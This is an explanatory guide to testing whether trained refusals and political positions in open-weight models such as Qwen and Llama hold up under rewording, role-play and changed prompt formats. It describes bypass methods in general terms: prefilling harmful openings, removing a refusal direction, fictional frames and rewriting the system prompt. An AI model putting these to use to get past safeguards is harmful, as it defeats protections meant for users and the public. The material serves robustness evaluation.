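# Testing whether fine-tuned refusals and positions in open models survive rewording, role-play and changed prompt formats

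## Open models, trained refusals and the text around a question

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the numbers that training sets inside the program, and run or modify the model on their own machine. Well-known examples are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude stay with the company that built them, and customers use them through an online service. Developers of both kinds train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Some also train them to take certain positions, as several Chinese developers do on Chinese history and politics. A model with either kind of training is a steered model. Such a model may refuse a question in one wording but answer it in another, or answer it once someone sets it in a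 role-play or changes the format of the surrounding text, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the training.

Here, "open" means that a model's weights can be downloaded, as it does in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). This is a weaker standard than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which requires the data recipe. None of the sixteen notable releases that Mozilla examined came with one. A tester can therefore have all of a model's weights but no list of the requests its developer trained it to refuse. Testers have to write that list themselves, and it will never be complete.

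### An event the model usually denies

In June 1989 the Chinese military killed several hundred people at protests in Beijing. When asked about this, Qwen models usually refuse to answer or deny the event, but occasionally they describe the killings correctly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports the same inconsistency in models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers. It treats the correct answers as a sign that the models have the knowledge and that training suppresses it. Two testers who each ask once could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

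The model's response when it doesn't give a correct account also varies, and a test has to distinguish the variants. For CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, reporters put several questions to Qwen. It often refused to discuss Tiananmen Square and added a reminder that questions should comply with the law. When asked a factual question about Winnie the Pooh, whom Chinese dissidents have compared to President Xi Jinping, it warned the user to use respectful language and suggested other questions about China's development. Both answers are refusals, because a refusal is any answer that declines the request, whether openly or by deflecting to another subject. The second is also a false refusal, meaning a refusal of a harmless request, since a factual question about a fictional bear is surely harmless.

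Asked about forced labour camps for Uyghurs, Qwen replied that there are none and described vocational training centres in Xinjiang. The reply contradicts the findings of human rights organisations, governments and international bodies, but a test that looked only for refusals would have counted it as an ordinary cooperative answer.

Qwen also calls the religious movement Falun Gong a "dangerous cult". That is mostly a judgement, so archives can't settle it as they can settle whether soldiers fired on a crowd. The denial about the camps and the verdict on Falun Gong are both positions, meaning the side a model takes or the account it gives on a contested question, but they need different scoring. A scorer can recognise a refusal without knowing anything about the event, but needs a reliable account of it to catch a false statement. A matter of opinion has no right answer, so the scorer can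 only record which side the model took and whether it takes the same side when the wording changes.

A single percentage can hide differences in how a model responds. Hirundo, an Israeli security start-up that is about to publish a "Westernized" version of Qwen, tested the original with 500 prompts on 15 topics. It told CBS News that on sensitive political prompts, Qwen produced censorship, propaganda-aligned framing or political bias 89.8% of the time. Hirundo has an obvious interest in a high number. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how often Qwen declined to answer and how often it stated something false.

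### How a model writes, and what training changes

Language models process text as tokens, which are short stretches of text such as a word, part of a word, a single letter or a comma (TechCentral.ie, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Given the text so far, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

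This procedure alone explains why the same question can get different answers on two runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the question about 1989 the model gives a probability of 0.9 to first tokens that begin a denial and 0.1 to first tokens that begin an account of the shootings. Software that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities will start the account in about one run out of ten. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that starts as an account tends to continue as one. Software that always takes the most probable token will never start the account, and a tester using that setting could ask a thousand times and conclude that the model can only produce a denial.

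The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text from websites, books and program code, and adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The result is the base model, which has most of the knowledge it will ever have but is not yet an assistant. After a question, it may write the answer, or it may write more questions, because exam papers list one question after another. If the pretraining text contained accounts of June 1989, the base model can probably continue a text on the subject.

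Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining. In its simplest form, people or another model write the response the developer wants for each of many requests, and training raises the probability of those responses token by token. To train a refusal, for example, the developer might pair a request for help committing a burglary with a polite refusal. To train a position, the developer might pair a question about Taiwan with the account that the developer, or the developer's government, prefers.

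Preference training starts from two answers to the same request. The developer or a paid rater marks one as better, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. If the better answer is a refusal, training pushes the model towards refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or an automatic scorer grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer doesn't have to write the desired refusal, only reward it when the model produces it.

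Developers also have to train models not to refuse harmless requests. If every training example containing the word "kill" ends in a refusal, the model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, so the training data needs similar harmless requests with helpful answers.

Whatever the method, the developer fine-tunes the model on a finite set of requests, most of them in one standard format. This changes how likely the model is to give each response to those requests. The developer relies on the change carrying over to other wordings and formats, but the training procedure does not guarantee that it will.

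A model's position can also come from pretraining. If most of the pretraining text on a subject favors one side, the base model is likely to favor that side too. A tester who wants to attribute a position to fine-tuning should put the same questions to the base model, if the developer has published one.

Calling a fine-tuned model "steered" can confuse fine-tuning with activation steering. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the change is saved in the file that others later run. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters the numbers the model computes as it runs.

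### What the model receives

When a user asks a harmless question such as "Which river flows through Vienna?", the model receives more than the question. The text starts with the system prompt, a standing instruction from whoever runs the model, such as "You are a helpful assistant. Answer briefly." The user's question comes next. Markers open and close both the system turn and the user's turn. A final marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues the text from there, most likely with "The Danube" and then a marker that closes the turn. At that closing marker, the software stops generating text and shows the user only "The Danube".

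The fixed markers make up the chat template. Each model family tends to have its own template, which chat software fills in without showing it to the user. The model receives the filled-in template as one sequence of tokens, with no separate, more authoritative channel for the system prompt. The system prompt influences the model because fine-tuning used many texts in which the assistant's turn obeyed the system turn.

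The wrapper is all the text around the question, including the system prompt, the chat template and any role-play frame. A surface change is a change to the question's wording or the wrapper that should not change the correct answer. For example, if a geography teacher in a play asks the Vienna question, the river is still the Danube, and the same frame does not change what happened in Beijing in 1989. If the model's answer changes, the tester learns something about its training.

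With a closed model, the provider controls much of the text around a question. It applies the template on its own servers, often adds a system prompt that customers never see, and may run filters, which are separate programs that screen the question on its way in and the answer on its way out. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls every token of that text. They can rewrite or delete the system prompt, leave out the template, or write the first words of the assistant's answer and let the model continue from there. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights but cannot make anyone switch them on. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in a joint paper on the risks of these models that safeguards run by a provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, as reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*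 (2026). Without filters, the trained behaviour is the only safeguard left, so a test of the downloaded model measures that behaviour.

Testers lose this advantage if they reach an open-weight model through someone else's website or paid service. The host may add its own system prompt or filter, and testers may be unable to tell a filter's refusal from the model's. CBS News did not report how it ran Qwen, so its examples are good evidence of what users can encounter but weaker evidence of what the model produces on its own.

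### How many people use open-weight models

This matters more because open-weight models are widely used as of late 2026. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, hosts more than 3 million public models, and developers have built over 170,000 variants on Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the platform's autumn report. The same summary reports that at the latest three leading machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports a Mozilla survey in which 79% of developers use open models, but only 51% of those users get them into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models.

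Downloads of open models have grown, but the counts are harder to trust and the exact level is unknown. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the figure of a year earlier. Five months later, Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion for Qwen alone within half a year, according to Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Alibaba also counted over 300,000 Qwen derivatives in August, well above the figure in Hugging Face's later report, so the company and the platform evidently count different things.

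Traffic is better evidence of use than downloads are. On Vercel's AI Gateway, which passes developers' requests to many different models, open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August 2026, up from 13% in April. They accounted for only 14% of spending because they are cheap. On OpenRouter, a similar service, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of usage in late 2024 to more than 45% by June 2026, according to figures cited by CBS News. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese models of all kinds handled about half of OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens in the second week of October.

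These services show only part of the market. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* warns against treating OpenRouter as the whole market, since many firms buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the large cloud companies. Omitting those purchases inflates the open-weight share. The data also misses models that companies run on their own hardware, which lowers the share, because those models send nothing through a gateway. Companies that run models this way have to supply any filters themselves.

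Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning a model further, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its built-in protections without changing its performance on ordinary tasks. A result for the original Qwen therefore cannot be assumed to hold for a compressed copy uploaded under a similar name. The companies advise users to check a file's cryptographic signature before studying its behaviour, because behavioural tests cannot establish which model the file contains.

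## What fine-tuning changes: response probabilities and knowledge

Fine-tuning changes how likely a model is to give each response to a prompt, and it may also change what the model knows. A tester who sees a refusal vanish after a rewording has to distinguish these two effects, because a shift in probabilities can easily look like a gain or loss of knowledge. For one common kind of training, a short formula gives the new probabilities.

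### Reward training with a penalty

If reinforcement learning maximised only the score, the optimal model would give all its probability to the top-scoring response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. Researchers have seen milder forms of it in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where the text becomes repetitive and less fluent. To prevent it, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the original.

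The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let x be the exact input text, including the system prompt and chat template, and let y be a complete response. Then p_base(y|x) is the conditional probability of the response, meaning how likely the base model is to produce y after exactly x, and p(y|x) is the same quantity for the model in training. For a fixed x,

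KL(p ‖ p_base) = Σ p(y|x) · log[ p(y|x) / p_base(y|x) ]

The sum runs over all possible responses, and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when both models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. Training tries to maximise

J(p) = Σ p(y|x) · r(x,y) − β · KL(p ‖ p_base)

Here r(x,y) is the reward, the number a scorer gives to response y after input x. The developer chooses β, a positive number. The larger β is, the more strongly training penalizes moving away from the base model.

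It takes little algebra to find the best p. Both terms fit under one sum:

J(p) = −β · Σ p(y|x) · log[ p(y|x) / ( p_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ]

The product in the inner denominator is not yet a set of probabilities, because its values need not add up to one. Dividing each of them by their total, Z(x) = Σ p_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), fixes that. With p_new as the name for the result, the objective becomes

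J(p) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p_new)

The first term is the same whatever the model does. The second is a penalty that disappears only when p equals p_new. So the best possible model is

p_new(y|x) = p_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Dymetman (2026) proves the result this way in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities adding up to one.

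The formula only multiplies the base model's probabilities. As long as the rewards are finite, training with a low score can make a response very rare, but it can't reduce the response's probability to zero unless it was already zero in the base model. Language models usually give every token at least a tiny probability, although the probability of a whole sequence can be "astronomically small", as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

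Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new evidence. The base model supplies the prior, the probability of each response before accounting for the reward. The factor exp(r(x,y)/β) is the evidence, and the fine-tuned model is the posterior, the updated probability. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response is acceptable, and β is 1, then p_new(y|x) is the probability that the base model wrote y, given that it wrote something acceptable. An equally strong reward for refusing therefore leaves a refusal less probable where the base model seldom refused, just as a positive test leaves a rare disease less probable than a common one.

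Korbak and colleagues call their Bayesian account preliminary. It doesn't explain why the average reward in earlier experiments rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, and it gives developers little help in choosing β.

### From reward to refusal rate

Suppose every response either refuses or answers. The odds of refusing are the probability of a refusal divided by the probability of an answer, so a refusal rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, here −2.20. For a particular refusal a and a particular answer b, the formula gives

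p_new(a|x) / p_new(b|x) = [ p_base(a|x) / p_base(b|x) ] · exp( (r(x,a) − r(x,b)) / β )

Z(x) appears in both probabilities and cancels. If all refusals earn one reward and all answers earn another, the same factor applies to the totals. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

new log-odds = base log-odds + (reward for refusing − reward for answering) / β

When rewards vary among the refusals or among the answers, the sum has the same form, but the shift is harder to calculate. The shift is then the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the refusals, minus the logarithm of the same average over the answers. Both averages weight each response by its probability in the base model.

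For a scorer that gives 1 to acceptable responses and 0 to the rest, Dymetman derives a shift of exactly 1/β. Raising a base model's share of acceptable responses from 10% to 90% takes a shift of 4.4, or a β of about 0.23. A model that starts at 50% needs only half that shift to reach 90%. Experiments that use the same β on different base models are therefore hard to compare, because the results depend on both the training and the starting point. Comparing two wordings of a request on one model raises the same difficulty.

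### A refusal that fails on a rewording

In an example with invented numbers, a base model refuses a request 10% of the time, which is log-odds of −2.20. Training adds 6 to the log-odds, which could come from a reward difference of 3 and a β of 0.5. The new log-odds are 3.80, or a refusal rate of 97.8%, which is high enough that few developers would worry about this request.

If someone rewords the request without changing its meaning, the base model might refuse only 2% of the time, which is a log-odds of −3.89. If training adds the full 6 to the log-odds here too, the model refuses 89% of the time. If training carries over only half as well and adds 3, the log-odds are −0.89 and the model refuses 29% of the time. The table also includes the original wording with half the shift.

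| Wording | Refusal rate in base model | Shift from training | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 6 | 97.8% |
| Reworded | 2% | 6 | 89% |
| Original | 10% | 3 | 69% |
| Reworded | 2% | 3 | 29% |

Fine-tuning has not changed the model's factual knowledge in any of these cases. When the model does answer, it can give the same answer as the base model, including the same mistakes.

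Lower starting odds and a weaker shift can each reduce the refusal rate without the other. The lower starting odds alone reduce it by 9 percentage points, and the weaker shift alone reduces it by 29. Together they reduce it by 69 points, far more than the sum of the two, because equal steps in log-odds change the percentage very little near 0% or 100% and a lot in the middle. A model that refuses almost every request in the original wording may therefore have no safety margin left, even though its refusal rate doesn't show this.

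A tester who has the base model can tell the causes apart by measuring the refusal rate for both wordings in both models and converting the four rates to log-odds. Subtracting the base model's log-odds from the fine-tuned model's gives the shift for each wording. If the shifts are equal, the difference comes from the starting odds. The estimates are imprecise when refusal rates are close to 0% or 100%. The gap between 99% and 99.9% is 2.3 in log-odds, yet a hundred runs could easily all be refusals at either rate.

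The example treats all answers alike, so training leaves the proportions among them unchanged from the base model. Training a model to take a position requires rewarding some answers more than others. Suppose a base model, asked about a historical event, gives a correct account 80% of the time, a denial 10% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time. A developer rewards denials most, refusals slightly less and correct accounts not at all, so that r/β is 5, 4 and 0 respectively. The factors exp(r/β) are about 148, 55 and 1, and Z(x) is about 21. After training, the model denies the event 70% of the time, refuses 26% of the time and gives the correct account about 4% of the time. These invented numbers produce a mixture close to that of the Qwen models' answers about June 1989.

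### Starting odds in real base models

Base models also refuse requests, at widely varying rates. According to *Base LLMs refuse too*, a LessWrong post, the base models it examined refused 48% of harmful requests, and their chat-tuned versions refused 90%. Chat training therefore raised the log-odds of refusing a harmful request by about 2.3. Both versions refused 3% of harmless requests. These figures are averages over many requests, so the shift for any one request could be quite different.

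*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal rates of 48% for the base version of Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B on one set of harmful queries. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a refusal rate of 21% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 98% or 99% after fine-tuning. That study counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't", so some of the increase could come from a change in how the model words refusals rather than how often it refuses.

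The text around a request can affect refusals more than the choice of base model. A comment under *Base LLMs refuse too* reports a test of Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public text collection. When the prompt had only labels for the user and the assistant, the model refused 13% of harmful requests. When a system prompt described a chat with a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were clumsy. The system prompt didn't tell the model to refuse anything. The weights were the same, so the difference came entirely from the prompt, which changed the probability of a refusal.

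Fine-tuning may not be the only source of a model's refusals, because the pretraining text of a recent model may already contain many transcripts of assistants that refuse. Developers can also deliberately include safety training in pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), this cut the success rate of a set of attacks on base models from 9.9% to 2.9% with one method and 1.0% with another, before any supervised fine-tuning. Comparing a fine-tuned model with such a base model would understate how much of the refusal behaviour the developer trained in.

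### Why the shift can differ between wordings

The formula applies to each input text separately, so it gives the correct new probabilities for a reworded request only if training has also optimised the model's response to that rewording. Training also shifts the probabilities for inputs outside the training set, because all inputs share the same weights, but no term in the objective controls that shift.

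Developers want fine-tuning to make refusal much more likely on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, so the model has to distinguish the two from their text. If rewording a harmful request removes the features that the training examples tied to refusal, the model may treat it more like a harmless one, and fine-tuning may then raise the probability of refusal by less.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, produced a shortcut of this kind in a small model. They pretrained it mostly to count the letter a in strings of letters, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b in strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The model could get every fine-tuning example right by counting the a's and adding one, but it did badly on new strings without that pattern. Its score on the fine-tuning data would not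 have revealed the problem. Refusal examples that are all direct questions in one chat template could give a model a similar shortcut, although this experiment doesn't establish that commercial models learn one.

### A thin change over intact abilities

Jain and colleagues studied what happens to an ability when fine-tuning makes it disappear from a model's output. In their letter-counting experiments, the model usually still had the ability. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons (the network's small computing units) from a model fine-tuned at a low learning rate restored much of its skill at counting a's. In most settings, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal values, could recover the count for the old task. The fine-tuned model also relearned that task in fewer training steps than a comparison model that had never learned it.

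They call the added part a "wrapper", meaning a small transformation inside the network that redirects an existing ability. This is unrelated to the wrapper of text around a question.

A further test used models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues pretrained them on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned them to leave twists out, and then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of this retraining, the models put a twist in 44% to 88% of their stories, depending on how the researchers had removed twists. A control model with no twists in its pretraining reached 31%. After 3,000 steps, the control model reached 81%, which matched several of the others. The best evidence that the ability survived fine-tuning is therefore how quickly it came back.

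These were small networks on artificial tasks, and the result depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Most of the evidence that abilities stayed intact comes from low learning rates. At higher rates, the old count was sometimes harder to read from the internal values. The findings also concern skills such as counting rather than facts about the world.

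Du and colleagues later studied how full-size models process factual statements. They gave a model a true sentence, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its internal values. They then gave it a false version, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one internal value at a time with the matching value from the true sentence. If a swap moved the model's output from "false" towards "true", that part of the network helped to represent the fact.

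Maps of these places were almost identical before and after fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the maps was about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, including one from the fine-tuning data. Internal values from the base model nearly always worked in the fine-tuned model, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning had added new ways of representing facts.

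Refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues calculated a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal values on harmful and harmless requests. When they used activation steering to remove the fine-tuned Llama model's own direction, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 1%. When they removed the base model's direction instead, the fine-tuned model still refused 95% of them.

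*Base LLMs refuse too* had concluded that chat training reinforces refusal mechanisms already present in two base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. The findings are compatible because they come from opposite transfers. A refusal direction taken from the chat model works in the base model, but one taken from the base model has little effect on the chat model.

Yu and colleagues searched base models for small groups of neurons that could produce refusals by themselves. In each of three models, they found such a group, containing less than 1% of the searched neurons. The model refused every harmful query when the other searched neurons were off, and none when only this group was off. Turning off a random group of the same size had much less effect. Because the search looked for neurons that would produce refusals, the 100% refusal rate shows that such a group exists, but not that the base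 model depends on that one group. Separate searches of the same model found groups that overlapped by only 26%.

During safety training, the overlap between the groups at neighbouring stages fell from 98% at the start to 78% after 20 stages. Each search began from the previous group, which makes a high overlap more likely, so if anything the figures understate the change. Yu and colleagues conclude that training gradually rebuilds the refusal mechanism. Jain and colleagues' description of a thin layer over an unchanged model therefore fits simple facts better than it fits refusal.

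### Most of the change comes in the first few tokens

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and the tokens before it. A shift of 6 in the log-odds could come from small changes across a hundred tokens or entirely from a change in the first one.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in an answer fine-tuning changes a model's token probabilities. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and computed the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B at each position in the answer. The divergence was high at the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once an answer was under way, the fine-tuned model continued it much as the base model would have. The researchers call this shallow safety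 alignment.

Qi and colleagues also tested the base models, which gave harmful responses to 69% (Llama) and 85% (Gemma) of the instructions. When they started the response with a stock refusal opening and let the base model continue, the rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the opening. The base models could already complete a refusal, and fine-tuning only had to make them start one. When the researchers instead started the fine-tuned models' responses with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer.

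The formula suggests that even careful training could produce this. If all answers earn the same reward, training multiplies the probability of every answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Once the opening settles whether the response refuses or answers, the optimal model therefore continues exactly as the base model would. Under such a reward, a model could meet the training objective by changing only its opening tokens.

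Qi and colleagues give a similar explanation for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start by helping and then stop, so supervised examples never cover that case. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scorer has almost none to penalize.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute the concentration of fine-tuning's effect in the opening tokens to the size of the learning signal. When training raises a token's probability, the push on its score is proportional to one minus its current probability. A refusal's opening token with a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, while a later token with a probability of 0.95 in the base model gets 0.05. They tested this on 256 harmful instructions,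 each with a refusal and a harmful response. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening for both kinds of response. It settled at around 0.5, whereas their proof assumes values close to 1, so the measurement supports a weaker version of the argument, in which later tokens get a smaller but still sizeable push.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the structure of the training loss instead. Early tokens influence all later predictions, so the weights behind them receive more of the training signal. Both explanations could be right.

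Refusal training doesn't have to be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes shallowness as normal in current models, but its method has the model assess the request before answering and moves most of the change to that assessment. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout the response on safety questions and low on general ones. Each method's developers made these measurements themselves, and high divergence shows only that the probabilities changed, not that the refusal will survive rewording.

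Qi and colleagues measured safety refusals. A trained position has no standard opening like "I cannot", and the sentence that takes a side may come well into the response. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that training a position changes probabilities at the same point in the response as training a refusal.

### Where real training departs from the formula

No developer computes p_new directly, because that would mean scoring every possible response. Reinforcement learning instead samples responses and adjusts the weights in small steps. Dymetman distinguishes two resulting errors. Training may fail to find the best weights, and even the best weights may be unable to represent p_new.

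He illustrates the limits of the weights with a toy model that writes three-token sequences. The reward is 1 if the last token matches the first, but the model chooses its last token without access to the first. As β falls, the model scores almost perfectly by writing only a few sequences, whereas the formula would have kept the full variety of correct ones. A real model's refusals may narrow similarly. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of cases, although repetitive training examples would produce the same pattern.

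The penalty itself pushes in this direction. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the usual form penalizes a model for writing things the starting model would not have written, but hardly penalizes it for dropping things the starting model would have written. Dymetman notes that some developers leave the penalty out. The formula then no longer applies.

The model in the penalty is often not the base model. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) notes that it is usually a pretrained model or one that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. *ARMOR* resets it to the best model so far. The shifts add up across resets, so two rounds with the same reward and β, each trained to its optimum, move the log-odds twice as far from the original model as one round would. The published value of β alone is therefore not enough to calculate how far training moved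 the refusal rate.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used form of preference training, adjusts the model directly on the rated pairs and can have the same optimum without a separate scorer. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), DPO's target matches the formula only if the preferences follow the statistical model that DPO assumes. That may not hold when raters disagree or contradict themselves.

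Supervised fine-tuning on example responses has no such penalty. If every example for a request is a refusal, the ideal solution gives those refusals all the probability, whatever the base model did. The model stays near its starting point because the developer uses a small learning rate and stops after a limited number of steps. The starting odds still matter because training begins from the base model's weights, but there is no β from which to predict the shift. With any training method, a tester can still measure the shift by comparing refusal rates in the base and fine-tuned models, but after supervised fine-tuning that shift is not a reward divided by β.

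### What counts as knowledge

The invented training in the worked example affects only whether the model refuses or answers, so it leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. In real training, a developer can also fine-tune a model on documents that contain new facts or false claims, and further training can weaken existing abilities. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes to the refusal mechanism may also alter weights that serve other purposes, which would explain why safety training sometimes reduces general performance. In support, they report that confining the updates to one small group of refusal neurons preserved 99.6% of the original models' abilities on average.

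Deciding whether training removed a fact requires a definition of what it means for a model to know a fact. Ordinary output is a poor criterion, because a model that denies an event in 96 runs out of 100 and describes it correctly in the other four would count as knowing about it only some of the time.

Under one workable definition, a model knows a fact if some fair way of asking gets it to state the fact more often than guessing would. The question must not give away the answer, and any further training used to elicit the answer must not teach it. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know the fact, because another question might have worked.

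The other definition relies on the model's internals. Jain and colleagues say that a model has a capability if a simple linear readout at some layer gives the right result for every input in a stated range. They compare this to an 8-bit adding circuit, which can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits. A model might likewise hold a fact in a form it can access when asked in Chinese but not in English. This definition can detect knowledge that never appears in the output, but the readout is a trained classifier and may pick up something that is only correlated with the fact. Jain and colleagues used several methods because each can mislead.

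A probe might find a trace of a fact that no question brings out, so the model would know the fact by one definition but not the other. A claim that knowledge survived fine-tuning, or that fine-tuning removed it, should therefore name the method and the range of inputs. A tester also has to check each suppressed fact individually, since Du and colleagues' results for cities and countries don't automatically extend to June 1989.

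## Setting up and scoring a test

A refusal rate depends partly on decisions the tester makes, such as which rewordings count as equivalent and which responses count as refusals. A tester who makes these decisions after reading the responses can choose them to favour a particular result. It is safer to settle them beforehand, in this order: state the behaviour being tested, choose the items, write the variants, have people check the variants, add harmless controls, and fix the settings. The tester then collects several responses to each prompt, scores them and analyses the scores.

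### Stating the behaviour and choosing items

A test needs a statement of the expected behavior that is specific enough to settle which changes to the prompt are fair. "The model declines to help plan a burglary, in English, in any wording and under any system prompt that doesn't mention crime" does this, while "The model refuses harmful requests" is too vague. The statement should also say what counts as a failure. If rewording a prompt turns a refusal into an answer, a developer checking that the refusal holds would score that as a failure, but a historian looking for a suppressed account of June 1989 would score it as a success.

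An item is one request and all its variants. The result can depend heavily on which subjects the items cover. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, with the same wording each time, on four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. He called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 responses got the same label. 89% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. The categories are rough because he sorted the prompts by keyword, but a test with many copyright requests would make a model look erratic.

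### Which changes are only on the surface

Deciding which changes to a prompt to accept is the hardest choice in the procedure. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes nothing needed to reach it. This rule works well for exam questions, which come with an answer key. It is harder to apply to refusals, because the expected answer is a judgement about whether the model should help, and context can change that judgement.

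A model can be right to change its category of response when the context of a request changes. For example, it might tell a hospital pharmacist the largest safe daily dose of a painkiller, but offer support to someone who asks the same question just after writing that they want to die. It can give a novelist the symptoms and suspense for a poisoning scene while leaving out the recipe. Positions raise the same problem, because "What does the Chinese government say happened in June 1989?" has a different right answer from "What happened in June 1989?"

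One workable rule is to judge a response by what someone could do with it outside the chat. Instructions for a weapon work just as well if a character in a story recites them, so a fictional frame around that request is a surface change. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses the same reasoning in scoring, counting a fictional answer as compliance if it contains the harmful specifics.

A variant in which the user claims a profession is harder to score, since the model can't verify the claim. A flip after such a claim is correct if the developer's published policy allows professionals more detail, but a fault if the policy disregards unverified claims. Many policies don't cover this case, and the tester should then report those variants separately instead of averaging them in with the rewordings.

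People should check the variants before they are used in the test. The fairest check is to show each variant to someone who hasn't seen the original, ask what a good model should do with it, and keep it as a surface change only if the answer matches the one for the original. This takes time, but unchecked items are often bad. For *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of requests to get around unjust or absurd rules, two reviewers examined 100 pilot items, and each rejected about one in six.

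Paraphrases written by a model need particular care because they can change the content of the original. Navarro Carranza (2025) found in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* that some added or dropped information despite automatic checks and up to three retries. Romanou and colleagues reported better results. They used a judge model, meaning a language model that grades text, to check samples of every kind of change, and three experts to label samples of the riskiest kinds. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

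### Harmless controls

A model that refused everything would pass any test made up only of harmful requests, so the test also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a question about how burglars choose houses from someone who wants to protect their own. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry describes a ready-made set of 450 prompts, which pairs requests that sound dangerous but are harmless with similar requests that are unsafe. FORTRESS, a Scale AI benchmark on national security and public safety, also pairs each harmful request with a harmless one.

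The controls should go through the same rewordings as the harmful items, because a drop in refusals of harmful requests can reflect a greater general willingness to answer rather than a specific weakness in the safety training. Suppose a role-play frame lowers refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 80% and refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 1%. The log-odds of refusing have fallen by about 2.5 in both groups, so the frame has made the model more willing to answer anything.

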